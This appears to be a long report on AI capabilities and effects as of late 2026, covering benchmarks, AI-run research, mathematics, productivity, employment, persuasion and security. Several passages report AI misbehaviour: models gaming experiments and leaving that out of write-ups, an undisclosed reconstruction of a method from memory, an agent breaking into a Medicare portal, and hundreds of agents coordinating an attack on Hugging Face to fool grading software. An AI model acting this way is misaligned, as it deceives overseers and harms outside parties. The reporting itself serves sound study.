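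The largest doubt is whether these tasks resemble real work, since they are self-contained, come with clear instructions and can be marked automatically. METR compares them to what a new hire or freelancer could do with little knowledge of the project, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's benchmark with figures OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. By these ratios, a model with a predicted horizon of a full working week could reliably manage only about an hour of real research. The comparison is rough because the companies chose their own tasks and standard of success, but differences in measurement alone are unlikely to explain so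 large a gap.

### Can AI do AI research?

The sudden-jump scenario depends on AI that can do AI research. Evidence from 2026 shows AI doing most of the engineering but little of the judging.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI took a recent paper on a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. It chose two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, cut them off from the internet, and gave each 3,000 hours of AI chip time to invent a technique that beat a strong existing one.

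Sol's best method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading. It also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye adjusted for that. Fable 5's method did not help. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that chance would eventually produce a good score, which Fable 5's notes describe as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out.

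Newer models whose training data probably included the paper still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the human method from memory, which its output did not disclose. Evidently, the idea was hard to carry out as well as to come up with.

This is a demanding test, though, because Epoch chose a technique that had already succeeded. Most human researchers given one attempt and the same budget would probably not have found anything as good. The 15% shows how far AI is from a notable success, but without a group of people attempting the same task, we can't tell how AI compares with a typical researcher.

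Two other tests support the same conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can't easily train models in this kind of judgement, because nobody has an automatic check for whether a research question is worth asking.

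Yet AI already seems to be speeding up research a great deal. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings of METR, which examined Anthropic from the inside. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably contributed more than half of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

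These findings are compatible. By the bottleneck formula, automating half of the working time can be enough to double the speed of research, and engineering could easily make up that half. A tenfold speed-up would require automating much of the judgement that the agents in these tests lacked. METR (2026) examined a version of Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, before its release and thought it unlikely, though uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research.

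### Exam questions and housework

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a collection of very difficult questions that academics wrote to challenge AI even as it improved. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model got 8% right. Astra scored 57.2% in September 2026, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The newer models could use tools such as web search, so the comparison somewhat overstates the improvement. Phan and colleagues had warned that a high score would show expert knowledge on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself be evidence of AGI.

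Robots have advanced less. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, which earlier robots could hardly do, but it often needed more than one try. At the end of that year the BEHAVIOR Challenge tested robot-control software on 50 household chores in a realistic simulation. The winning team scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished chores. Robots have probably improved since then, but from a starting point far below that of language models. Driving is the main exception, though the machines that do it can't do household chores. Waymo compared 57 million driverless miles with human driving and found far fewer injuries with the driverless cars.

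### Which definitions of human level are met?

As of December 2026, AI is not at human level on the strict definition, which requires a system to match the typical person in every capacity. Huxiu describes a Google DeepMind framework that splits thinking into ten faculties, and reports that current models are ahead of most people in mathematics, factual memory and recognising patterns, but behind the typical person in learning from new experience, keeping track of a long conversation and reading social situations.

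MIRI's version is closer to being met, because it emphasises solving unfamiliar problems and carrying lessons from one field to another. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence for the first but weaker evidence for the second, since Astra loses the shorthand it invents for a game when that game ends. MIRI's list of four tests was also in the wrong order. Models passed for human in short conversations by 2025, and they now have more than enough knowledge for most university exams. But MIRI put making coffee in a stranger's kitchen before earning a degree, and making coffee looks harder.

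Measured by jobs, AI falls well short of human level. The jobs in Nilsson's 80% included roofers' helpers and home health aides. If Jones and Tonetti are right that work a person could do remotely makes up about a third of GDP, software that did all of it perfectly would probably still fall short of Nilsson's threshold without capable robots. Current software doesn't yet do all of that remote work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The result is especially unfavorable because research and writing at a computer should suit these models better than most occupations would, though it comes from a single small employer with high standards.

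The cost definition, like the jobs test, covers nearly all valuable work, so AI that fails the jobs test also fails the cost definition, however cheap the software. OpenAI's charter requires only "most" economically valuable work, but the systems of 2026 have not been shown to do that much either.

AI meets none of the three definitions because it falls short, in overlapping ways, on physical skill, judgement and learning on the job. Brockman and Huang could still defend their claims with a looser definition. If generality alone is enough, AGI arrived years before Astra, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas has a better case than they do.

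### Forecasts from 2011 to 2013

Alexander Kruel asked researchers for the years by which they thought human-level AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that no global catastrophe stopped progress. Four of the answers show how widely they differed:

| Respondent | 10% | 50% | 90% | What can be scored by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Loosemore | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 | All three dates have passed |
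| Nils Nilsson | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | Nothing yet |
| Brandon Rohrer, a roboticist | 2032 | 2052 | 2072 | Nothing yet |
| Kevin Korb, a computer scientist | 2050 | 2200 | 2500 | Nothing yet |

Loosemore's forecast was too early. At the end of 2025 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, on software tasks alone, so AI was not yet roughly as good as people at science. A standard way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Loosemore's three answers score 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, an average of 0.36. Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25. Even so, Loosemore expected AI to be good at programming and science in the 2020s, which many of the other respondents would have thought absurd.

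How well the remaining forecasts have fared depends on the definition of human-level AI. Nilsson's dates refer to AI that can do about 80% of jobs, and nothing so far has cast doubt on them. Kruel's later wording covered programming, engineering, mathematics and science, and allowed for unevenness. AI has arguably already met the mathematical part and much of the programming part. If science and engineering follow by 2030, AI will have met Kruel's test before the dates by which Rohrer and Korb gave it even a 10% chance. Korb's dates would then be far off, though a single outcome can't show that a 10% forecast was unreasonable.

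### What surveys got wrong

Surveys ask more people and can cover separate abilities, which makes their forecasts easier to check. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would outdo people at particular tasks. The median answers included 2024 for translation, 2026 for writing a school essay, 2027 for driving a truck, 2031 for working in a shop and 2053 for surgery. Machines were writing passable school essays by about 2023. The researchers' biggest error was in mathematics, where they expected that in about 43 years, or around 2060, AI would prove theorems good enough for the top journals. AI did this more than thirty years early.

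The same researchers gave even odds that AI would outdo people at every task by about 2061. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers, that date had moved up to 2047. But when they asked about machines that could take over every occupation, the date was 2116. A machine that is better and cheaper at every task should be able to do every job, so most of the 69-year difference probably comes from the wording of the question. Anyone who quotes one of these dates as the experts' view should include that wording.

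The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked its expert panel about AI's effects, and reported the answers in late 2025. The median panelist expected AI by 2040 to matter about as much as electricity or the car. The panel gave a 32% chance that it would matter at least as much as the printing press or the industrial revolution, which is close to what Karnofsky means by transformative. The panel answered before the advances of 2026 and has probably revised its views since.

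### Forecasts of the past two years

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the match may be partly luck, but the original forecast currently looks more accurate than Cotra's revised view.

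*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, described AI automating AI research within about two years. Progress since then has been faster than in the scenario by one measure and slower by another. Mowshowitz notes that research speed at Anthropic doubled several months earlier than in the scenario. Naam finds that the scenario overstated, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI could reliably do at OpenAI and Google. Both can be true if speeding up a laboratory takes much less autonomy than Kokotajlo and colleagues assumed.

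The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had long been sceptical of early dates for human-level AI, mainly because models don't learn on the job. In November 2026 Patel announced that he had changed his mind, and now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's sudden progress in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, Ege Erdil gave 2040 as the median date for full automation, and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

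Patel and Erdil drew different conclusions from the same results. Patel takes mathematics as a preview of what will happen in AI development and then in other fields. But in mathematics a computer can check a proof, nobody has to wait for an experiment, and none of the work is physical. The fewer of these advantages a field has, the less we can infer about it from mathematics. Programming has most of them, AI research has some, and nursing has almost none. Erdil's date is also for something harder, full automation, which includes nursing.

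### Progress without a copy of the brain

All of this progress came from large trained networks, not close copies of the brain. That counts against Loosemore's view that only designs close to human cognition could work, because these quite different systems now do mathematics and programming he would have counted as signs of success.

The method also helps explain why the results are so uneven. A trained network becomes good at whatever its developers have data for and can reward, which is why research mathematics came before folding laundry. A faithful copy of a human brain would presumably have the full range of human abilities, so its makers could say fairly exactly when they had reached human level. If developers keep training networks instead, machines could overtake people at one kind of work after another for years, and Brockman and Walsh could both remain right about different tasks.

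## What AI has changed so far in science, work and public life

AI that meets none of the three definitions of human level has transformed at least one field, pure mathematics. Its measured effects on productivity, employment and politics have so far been much smaller.

### A record year in mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. In the six months before December 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, resolved 32 of the top 100. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than 32 in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, and no more than four in any single year.

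Ranking problems by how often papers mention them avoids a weakness of some earlier counts, many of which used the problems of Paul Erdős. He left a great many, some of them obscure. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial intelligence* reports that 111 Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" on the main list between January 2024 and August 2025, but somebody had solved a few of these years earlier without the list's editor knowing. That is unlikely to happen with a problem that hundreds of papers mention. However, mentions measure fame, which is not quite the same as importance.

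The largest batch of results came on October 6, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that an internal model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42% of them, it produced a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven.

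Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for a typical result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about eleven times that including the failures, or $1,100 to $11,000. Even $11,000 would pay a mathematician for only a month or two.

The most famous result of the year concerns prime numbers. A formula predicts roughly how many primes there are below any number x. How large its error can be depends on where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann guessed that they all lie on its centre line. OpenAI's October release included a 199-page proof that the outer quarter of the strip, an eighth on each side, contains no zeros. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved Riemann's full hypothesis.

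Ignoring smaller factors, the October result limits the formula's error to x^(7/8), and the full hypothesis limits it to x^(1/2). There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. The October proof guarantees that the formula's prediction of that number is within about 5% of the truth, and the November proof guarantees it to within one part in ten billion.

### Why mathematics changed first

Mathematicians can often check an answer far faster than they can find one. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about formulas that turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. According to the conjecture, if such a formula passes a certain test, another formula of the same kind can undo it. In July 2026 Alpöge and the AI model Claude Fable found a formula that passes the test but cannot be undone. Anyone could confirm this by running the test and finding two different lists that the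 formula turns into the same one. The model produced its answer on a Sunday afternoon, and mathematicians had verified it by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026).

Mathematics also requires no laboratory, and almost everything mathematicians know is in writing. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite technique of his in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The technique is borrowed from a different branch of mathematics, and he and a few colleagues had used it in recent papers. Few people could have known both problems and the technique well enough to connect them, but the AI may have been able to because so much mathematics is written down.

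Counterexamples, like the one to the Jacobian conjecture, are a minority in two sets of AI results, so the evidence doesn't suggest that AI is mainly good at finding them and less good at general arguments. They made up 21% of OpenAI's October results. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had found over the previous decade.

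Easy checking can't be the whole explanation, because progress hasn't sped up in some other fields where results are easy to check. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares the pace of discovery in several fields up to August. Chess programs are easy to test against one another, but the leading one, Stockfish, was improving no faster than before. Programs for planning and scheduling weren't improving any faster either. Possible reasons given in the analysis include lower spending on using AI in these fields, problems that are harder for language models, and companies keeping their discoveries secret.

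Timing may be another reason. The same analysis found no acceleration in progress on matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing. Between 1990 and 2024, researchers lowered the exponent that measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices only from 2.3755 to 2.3713. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI then lowered it to 2.25 and proved that it can go no lower. This drop came within three months of the analysis and was about 29 times as large as the one over the previous 34 years.

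For people outside mathematics, little has changed yet. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. Leech and colleagues agree about the result on primes, because it mainly guarantees that methods that already worked well are reliable. Aaronson still expects some of the ideas to become useful once people understand them, because mathematics has often helped other sciences later. Understanding them will take time. Researchers in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics, posted 377 new papers in January 2026 and 743 in July, and someone has to decide which are worth reading. AI might take over that work too, and practical uses could then arrive sooner.

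### AlphaFold, a truly narrow system

The models behind these results can also write letters and debug software. AlphaFold is a better test of how much narrow AI can change, because it predicts the shapes of proteins and can't do those other tasks.

A protein is a long chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years, and biologists had determined roughly 200,000 in half a century. In 2022 Google DeepMind published AlphaFold's predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, almost every one known to science. Two years later Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

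AlphaFold's predictions seem to have increased laboratory work rather than replaced it. An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which Google DeepMind publicised in 2025, found that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. A predicted shape helps them interpret blurry measurements and choose what to examine next. The comparison may exaggerate AlphaFold's effect, since the most productive laboratories were probably quick to adopt it. Experiments also remain necessary to check the predictions. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues showed in 2023 that even predictions AlphaFold rated as very reliable sometimes differed from the measured shape, both overall and in the fine details that matter for designing a drug.

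AlphaFold has helped with the early stages of drug development. Feng Ren and colleagues at the company Insilico Medicine used a structure it predicted to look for a molecule that would attach to a protein involved in liver cancer. They found one within 30 days, after making only seven compounds, but it attached weakly. Developing a drug usually takes more than ten years, and about nine in ten drugs that reach human trials fail, often because they have harmful side effects or don't help patients. Knowing the shape of one protein does little to help researchers predict either problem. By the end of 2025, US regulators had not approved any drug discovered mainly by AI.

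The bottleneck formula would predict this. If better protein structures cut drug development from twelve years to eleven, it would be only 9% faster.

### Productivity and company revenue

Productivity, or output per hour worked, is the most direct measure of whether AI is making the economy more efficient. In the third quarter of 2026, US productivity outside farming was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This is close to the average annual growth of 2.2% since 1947.

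The figure for the quarter alone was much higher, equivalent to growth of 4.9% a year, the fastest since 2020. But quarterly figures vary a lot, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics had first estimated this one at 3.6%. The revision also changed the growth over the whole year, which had been 2.1% in the Bureau's earlier release, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. If AI were adding a few tenths of a percentage point to growth each year, the effect would be no larger than this revision, and economists would need several years of data to be confident of it.

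| Period | US productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than it did in the 2010s, but ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, written for the US central bank, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on total productivity has been small and that the pickup probably has older causes. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They completed most of the analysis in June, so it can't reflect the effects of models released since then.

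There are stronger signs in individual industries. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that since generative AI arrived, productivity in that sector, which includes software, has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. One would expect AI to help this sector first, but the sector also includes some of the companies selling AI, so part of the increase may reflect their own booming sales rather than more efficient work by their customers. A small sector also has a limited effect on the whole economy. If an industry that produces 5% of output becomes 10% more productive, the economy gains about 0.5%.

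Companies are more enthusiastic. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that executives increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. They may be seeing gains still too small to detect in national figures, but they also have an incentive to impress investors.

In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported that developments related to AI could be driving about a third of US growth. That share doesn't measure how much work AI is doing, because building a data centre adds to GDP at once, whether or not anyone later makes good use of it. AI investment is also pushing interest rates up, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), although lower investment in housing has offset this for now.

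Customers are paying for AI as well as trying it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, twelve times what it was a year earlier. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in another $10 billion. Together, this equals only about a third of one percent of US GDP for the quarter, and some of the money came from other countries.

Revenue can also understate a technology's effect, because customers may gain far more than they pay. If a firm pays $10,000 for software that saves it $100,000 of work, the seller records only $10,000 in revenue. Such savings should eventually appear in productivity statistics, but so far they are hard to find there.

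### Three studies of young workers

If AI were replacing workers, people starting their careers might be affected first, since a firm can stop hiring more easily than it can dismiss experienced staff. Studies from three countries have reached different conclusions about whether this is happening.

| Country | Young workers in jobs exposed to AI | Workers overall |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Employment 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs | No widespread job losses |
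| France | Permanent hiring fell more than in less exposed jobs | No discernible fall in headcount |
| Canada | Hiring fell, but it also fell in jobs with little exposure | No broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring |

The American study, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, uses payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. It rates each occupation by how much of its work a language model could do, then follows employment from November 2022 to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. The 19% gap comes from comparing these changes:

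1 − (0.89 / 1.10) ≈ 19%

About half of the gap is growth that exposed occupations missed, and the rest is an actual fall in employment. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment has held steady or grown where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Higher interest rates alone do not easily explain this pattern, particularly as the gap was still widening long after rates had peaked.

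Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. The gap is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. The firms in their data are bigger than average, and exposed occupations make up a larger share of their sample than of the national workforce. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

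The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found a similar pattern in a country with different labour laws, which makes a purely American explanation less likely. Permanent jobs are useful to study in France because permanent staff are difficult to dismiss, so a cautious employer would cut hiring first. The study still can't separate the effects of AI from those of everything else that happened to the same occupations after 2022.

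Statistics Canada found that young Canadians had more trouble getting hired even in jobs that AI can barely do, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Something other than AI must therefore be holding back youth hiring. If the same is true elsewhere, headlines that blame AI for all unemployment among young graduates are wrong. AI could still be making hiring somewhat worse in exposed occupations, but the effect might be too small to show up in the Canadian data.

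The studies therefore disagree about how much AI is hurting young workers, but agree that it has not caused large job losses overall. In the American data, total employment grew by 6%, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI still grew by 4%. American workers received 52.7% of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' records began in 1947. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would push this share down, but so would many other things, and the share had been falling for years before people began using chatbots at work.

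### Can AI change political opinions?

AI can now argue better than people whose job is to persuade. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, AI persuaded people more effectively than debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than the changes of opinion people often report in experiments, because donors give up their own money.

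In an experiment with 3,160 people, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot secretly argue against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade moved it by 21 points.

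The two studies are consistent, since both found that AI is persuasive when people are willing to listen to its arguments. The covert chatbot could argue only when the topic came up, which may not have been often. Ngo's persuasive machine, which manipulates people without their noticing, is therefore further away than the results on debate champions might suggest, at least for ordinary chatbots that people use mainly for other things.

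Open persuasion is also limited because a campaign must first get people to take part. If one voter in 21 had such a conversation, and the effect lasted, average opinion would move by one point, the same as eight weeks of covert arguments to everyone. Moving it by ten points would require conversations with nearly half of all voters. A one-point shift could decide a close election, but changing someone's opinion about one economic policy may not change their vote, and rival parties can use the same models. So far these experiments show that AI can change the opinions of people who agree to talk to it, but not that it can change a country's politics.

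### Breaking into computers, and fixing them

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, a December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, describes how both models took over a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network is meant to resemble a well-protected organisation, and the institute had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, less than a human expert would charge for a day. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

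The test was easier than a real attack. The models' safeguards were off, a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, and there were no defenders who might notice an intruder and shut it out. The result is still strong evidence of ability, because no comparable model had succeeded with the same advantages a few months before.

Outside such tests, the clearest effect is on the number of flaws that people find in widely used software. *How much has discovery accelerated?* collected the figures for several projects:

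| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026, up to | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (June 24) | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (August 5) | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) | 2.5 times |

AI systems or AI security companies are credited in the records with finding 15 of the 36 flaws in cURL, which programs use to transfer data, but only 26 of Microsoft's 1,927. Some discoverers probably used AI without mentioning it, and some of the increase may have come from people looking harder because they feared what AI would find. Many of the flaws are also minor. In cURL, 12 of the 15 linked to AI were in the lowest severity category.

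Software makers can fix each disclosed flaw, so a rising count may be good news. The effect on society depends on how many flaws criminals use, and that number has risen much less. The security company VulnCheck found that disclosures rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while the number of flaws known to have been used in attacks rose by 10%. Attacks often come months or years after a flaw becomes public, so the 10% rise could be the start of a larger one. It could also mean that defenders are keeping up. AI agents have broken into real systems in 2026, but some of those cases began with agents exceeding their instructions, not with criminals.

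The required expertise is also falling. Anthropic reported that engineers with no formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack by morning. They supplied little more than the request, whereas the malicious expert in the narrow-tool scenario had to supply much of the skill. However, the engineers were using a model that Anthropic had chosen not to release to everyone.

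### How large are these changes?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three levels of change make it easier to compare such different effects. Nuclear weapons are an example of the lowest level, electricity of the middle level, and the industrial revolution of the highest.

| Field | Kind of AI | Highest level the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Uneven and general | Narrowly transformative |
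| Protein structures | Narrow | Narrowly transformative |
| Computer security | Uneven and general | Narrowly transformative, if real networks prove as vulnerable as simulated ones |
| Work and productivity | Uneven and general | None yet |
| Political opinion | Uneven and general | None yet |

Mathematics has the best claim to this level of change. A proof remains available once others have it, and after the October release Tim Santens, another mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts, expected research in the subject to need "a massive transformation". But nuclear weapons, the standard example of this level, changed a field that affected everyone's safety, whereas few people would notice if pure mathematics changed completely, unless Aaronson is right that the ideas will eventually spread.

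AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can reach the lowest level too, and it did so several years before the general models. This supports the view of Goldfeder and colleagues that specialised systems can be very effective. Since then, general models have produced most of the new effects, in fields as different as number theory and software security, without needing a separate system for each. On the evidence of 2026, narrow AI can transform a field that has one well-defined problem at its centre and plenty of data about it, but few fields have both.

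Neither kind of AI has reached the middle level, because neither has clearly raised productivity across the economy. American manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so AI has not yet made factories more efficient, whatever its effects on the work of programmers and mathematicians.

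## What self-directed systems have done so far

Unintelligent software can do serious damage when nobody checks its actions. Two clear examples come from the American stock market, where, years before ChatGPT, programs were already placing orders faster than people could review them.

### Two market accidents

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, an investment firm set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts using an automated program. The contracts, whose value followed the share prices of large American companies, were worth more than $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the commission that regulates such trading. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes the program's very simple rule: each minute, it offered contracts equal to 9% of the number traded in the minute before, whatever the price.

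The rule treats heavy trading as a sign of many buyers, but bad economic news from Europe had made buyers scarce that day. High-speed traders, also using programs, bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, which raised trading volume without adding anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. If this doubled the volume from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the program would have doubled its own sales from 1,800 a minute to 3,600. The program finished selling in about 20 minutes. The same firm had once taken more than five hours to complete a sale of that size, partly because people placed some of the orders.

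Share indexes that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the regulators' final report. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from those of moments earlier, some as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. An automatic five-second pause stopped the fall in the futures market, and most prices had recovered by about three o'clock. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, but investors who had sold at, say, half the normal price had to accept the loss.

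Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms" in an earlier statement on the crash. Within weeks, regulators began briefly halting trading in any large company's shares when the price moved too far too quickly, and they later limited how far prices could move. In November 2010 they adopted a rule that made brokers check orders automatically before sending them to the market.

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, broke that rule less than two years later. It had installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, where an obsolete program started running again. The program could no longer detect when it had finished filling an order, so it kept buying and selling. On August 1, 2012, it turned 212 customer orders into four million orders in 45 minutes, according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). Knight ended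 up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, Courthouse News reports, citing the official order. Getting out of these positions cost the company more than $460 million.

People had a chance to prevent it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alarms and nobody acted on them. When staff responded, they made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. Investors rescued Knight within days, and it merged with a rival the next year.

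Both programs chose when and how much to trade, but they followed fixed rules, so they were self-directed only in the weakest sense. They did so much harm because they had direct access to money and acted faster than anyone could intervene. Knight's owners bore most of its loss, so other firms had a strong reason to avoid the same mistake.

### Agents that broke into computer systems

AI agents in 2026 choose steps that no programmer wrote down. In several cases, agents working on an ordinary assignment or a test got into computers without permission.

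In June, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the Australian government released to reconstruct what happened next. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, deleted anything or kept a way back in.

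The delay in reporting the breach caused more anger than the damage did. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12 but did not tell the agency that runs Medicare until September 10, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's security staff noticed the email a day and a half later. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he also raised the case in a speech at the United Nations, and that the problem might extend to three other government systems. Australia has set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans an AI safety law for 2027.

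The largest incident came in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and meant each agent to work alone. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Their assignments did not include attacking any outside company.

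*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written on behalf of METR and another research group, examined why the agents carried out the attack. The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the marking software worked. Many of them had impossible tasks and had already found a way to produce the required answers by cheating. They believed the software would also check how they had got those answers, so they wanted to fool it. OpenAI's version of the software made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

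Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and needed AI to help them read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI also chose which dates they could study. Their conclusions about motive are still fairly strong, because they could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

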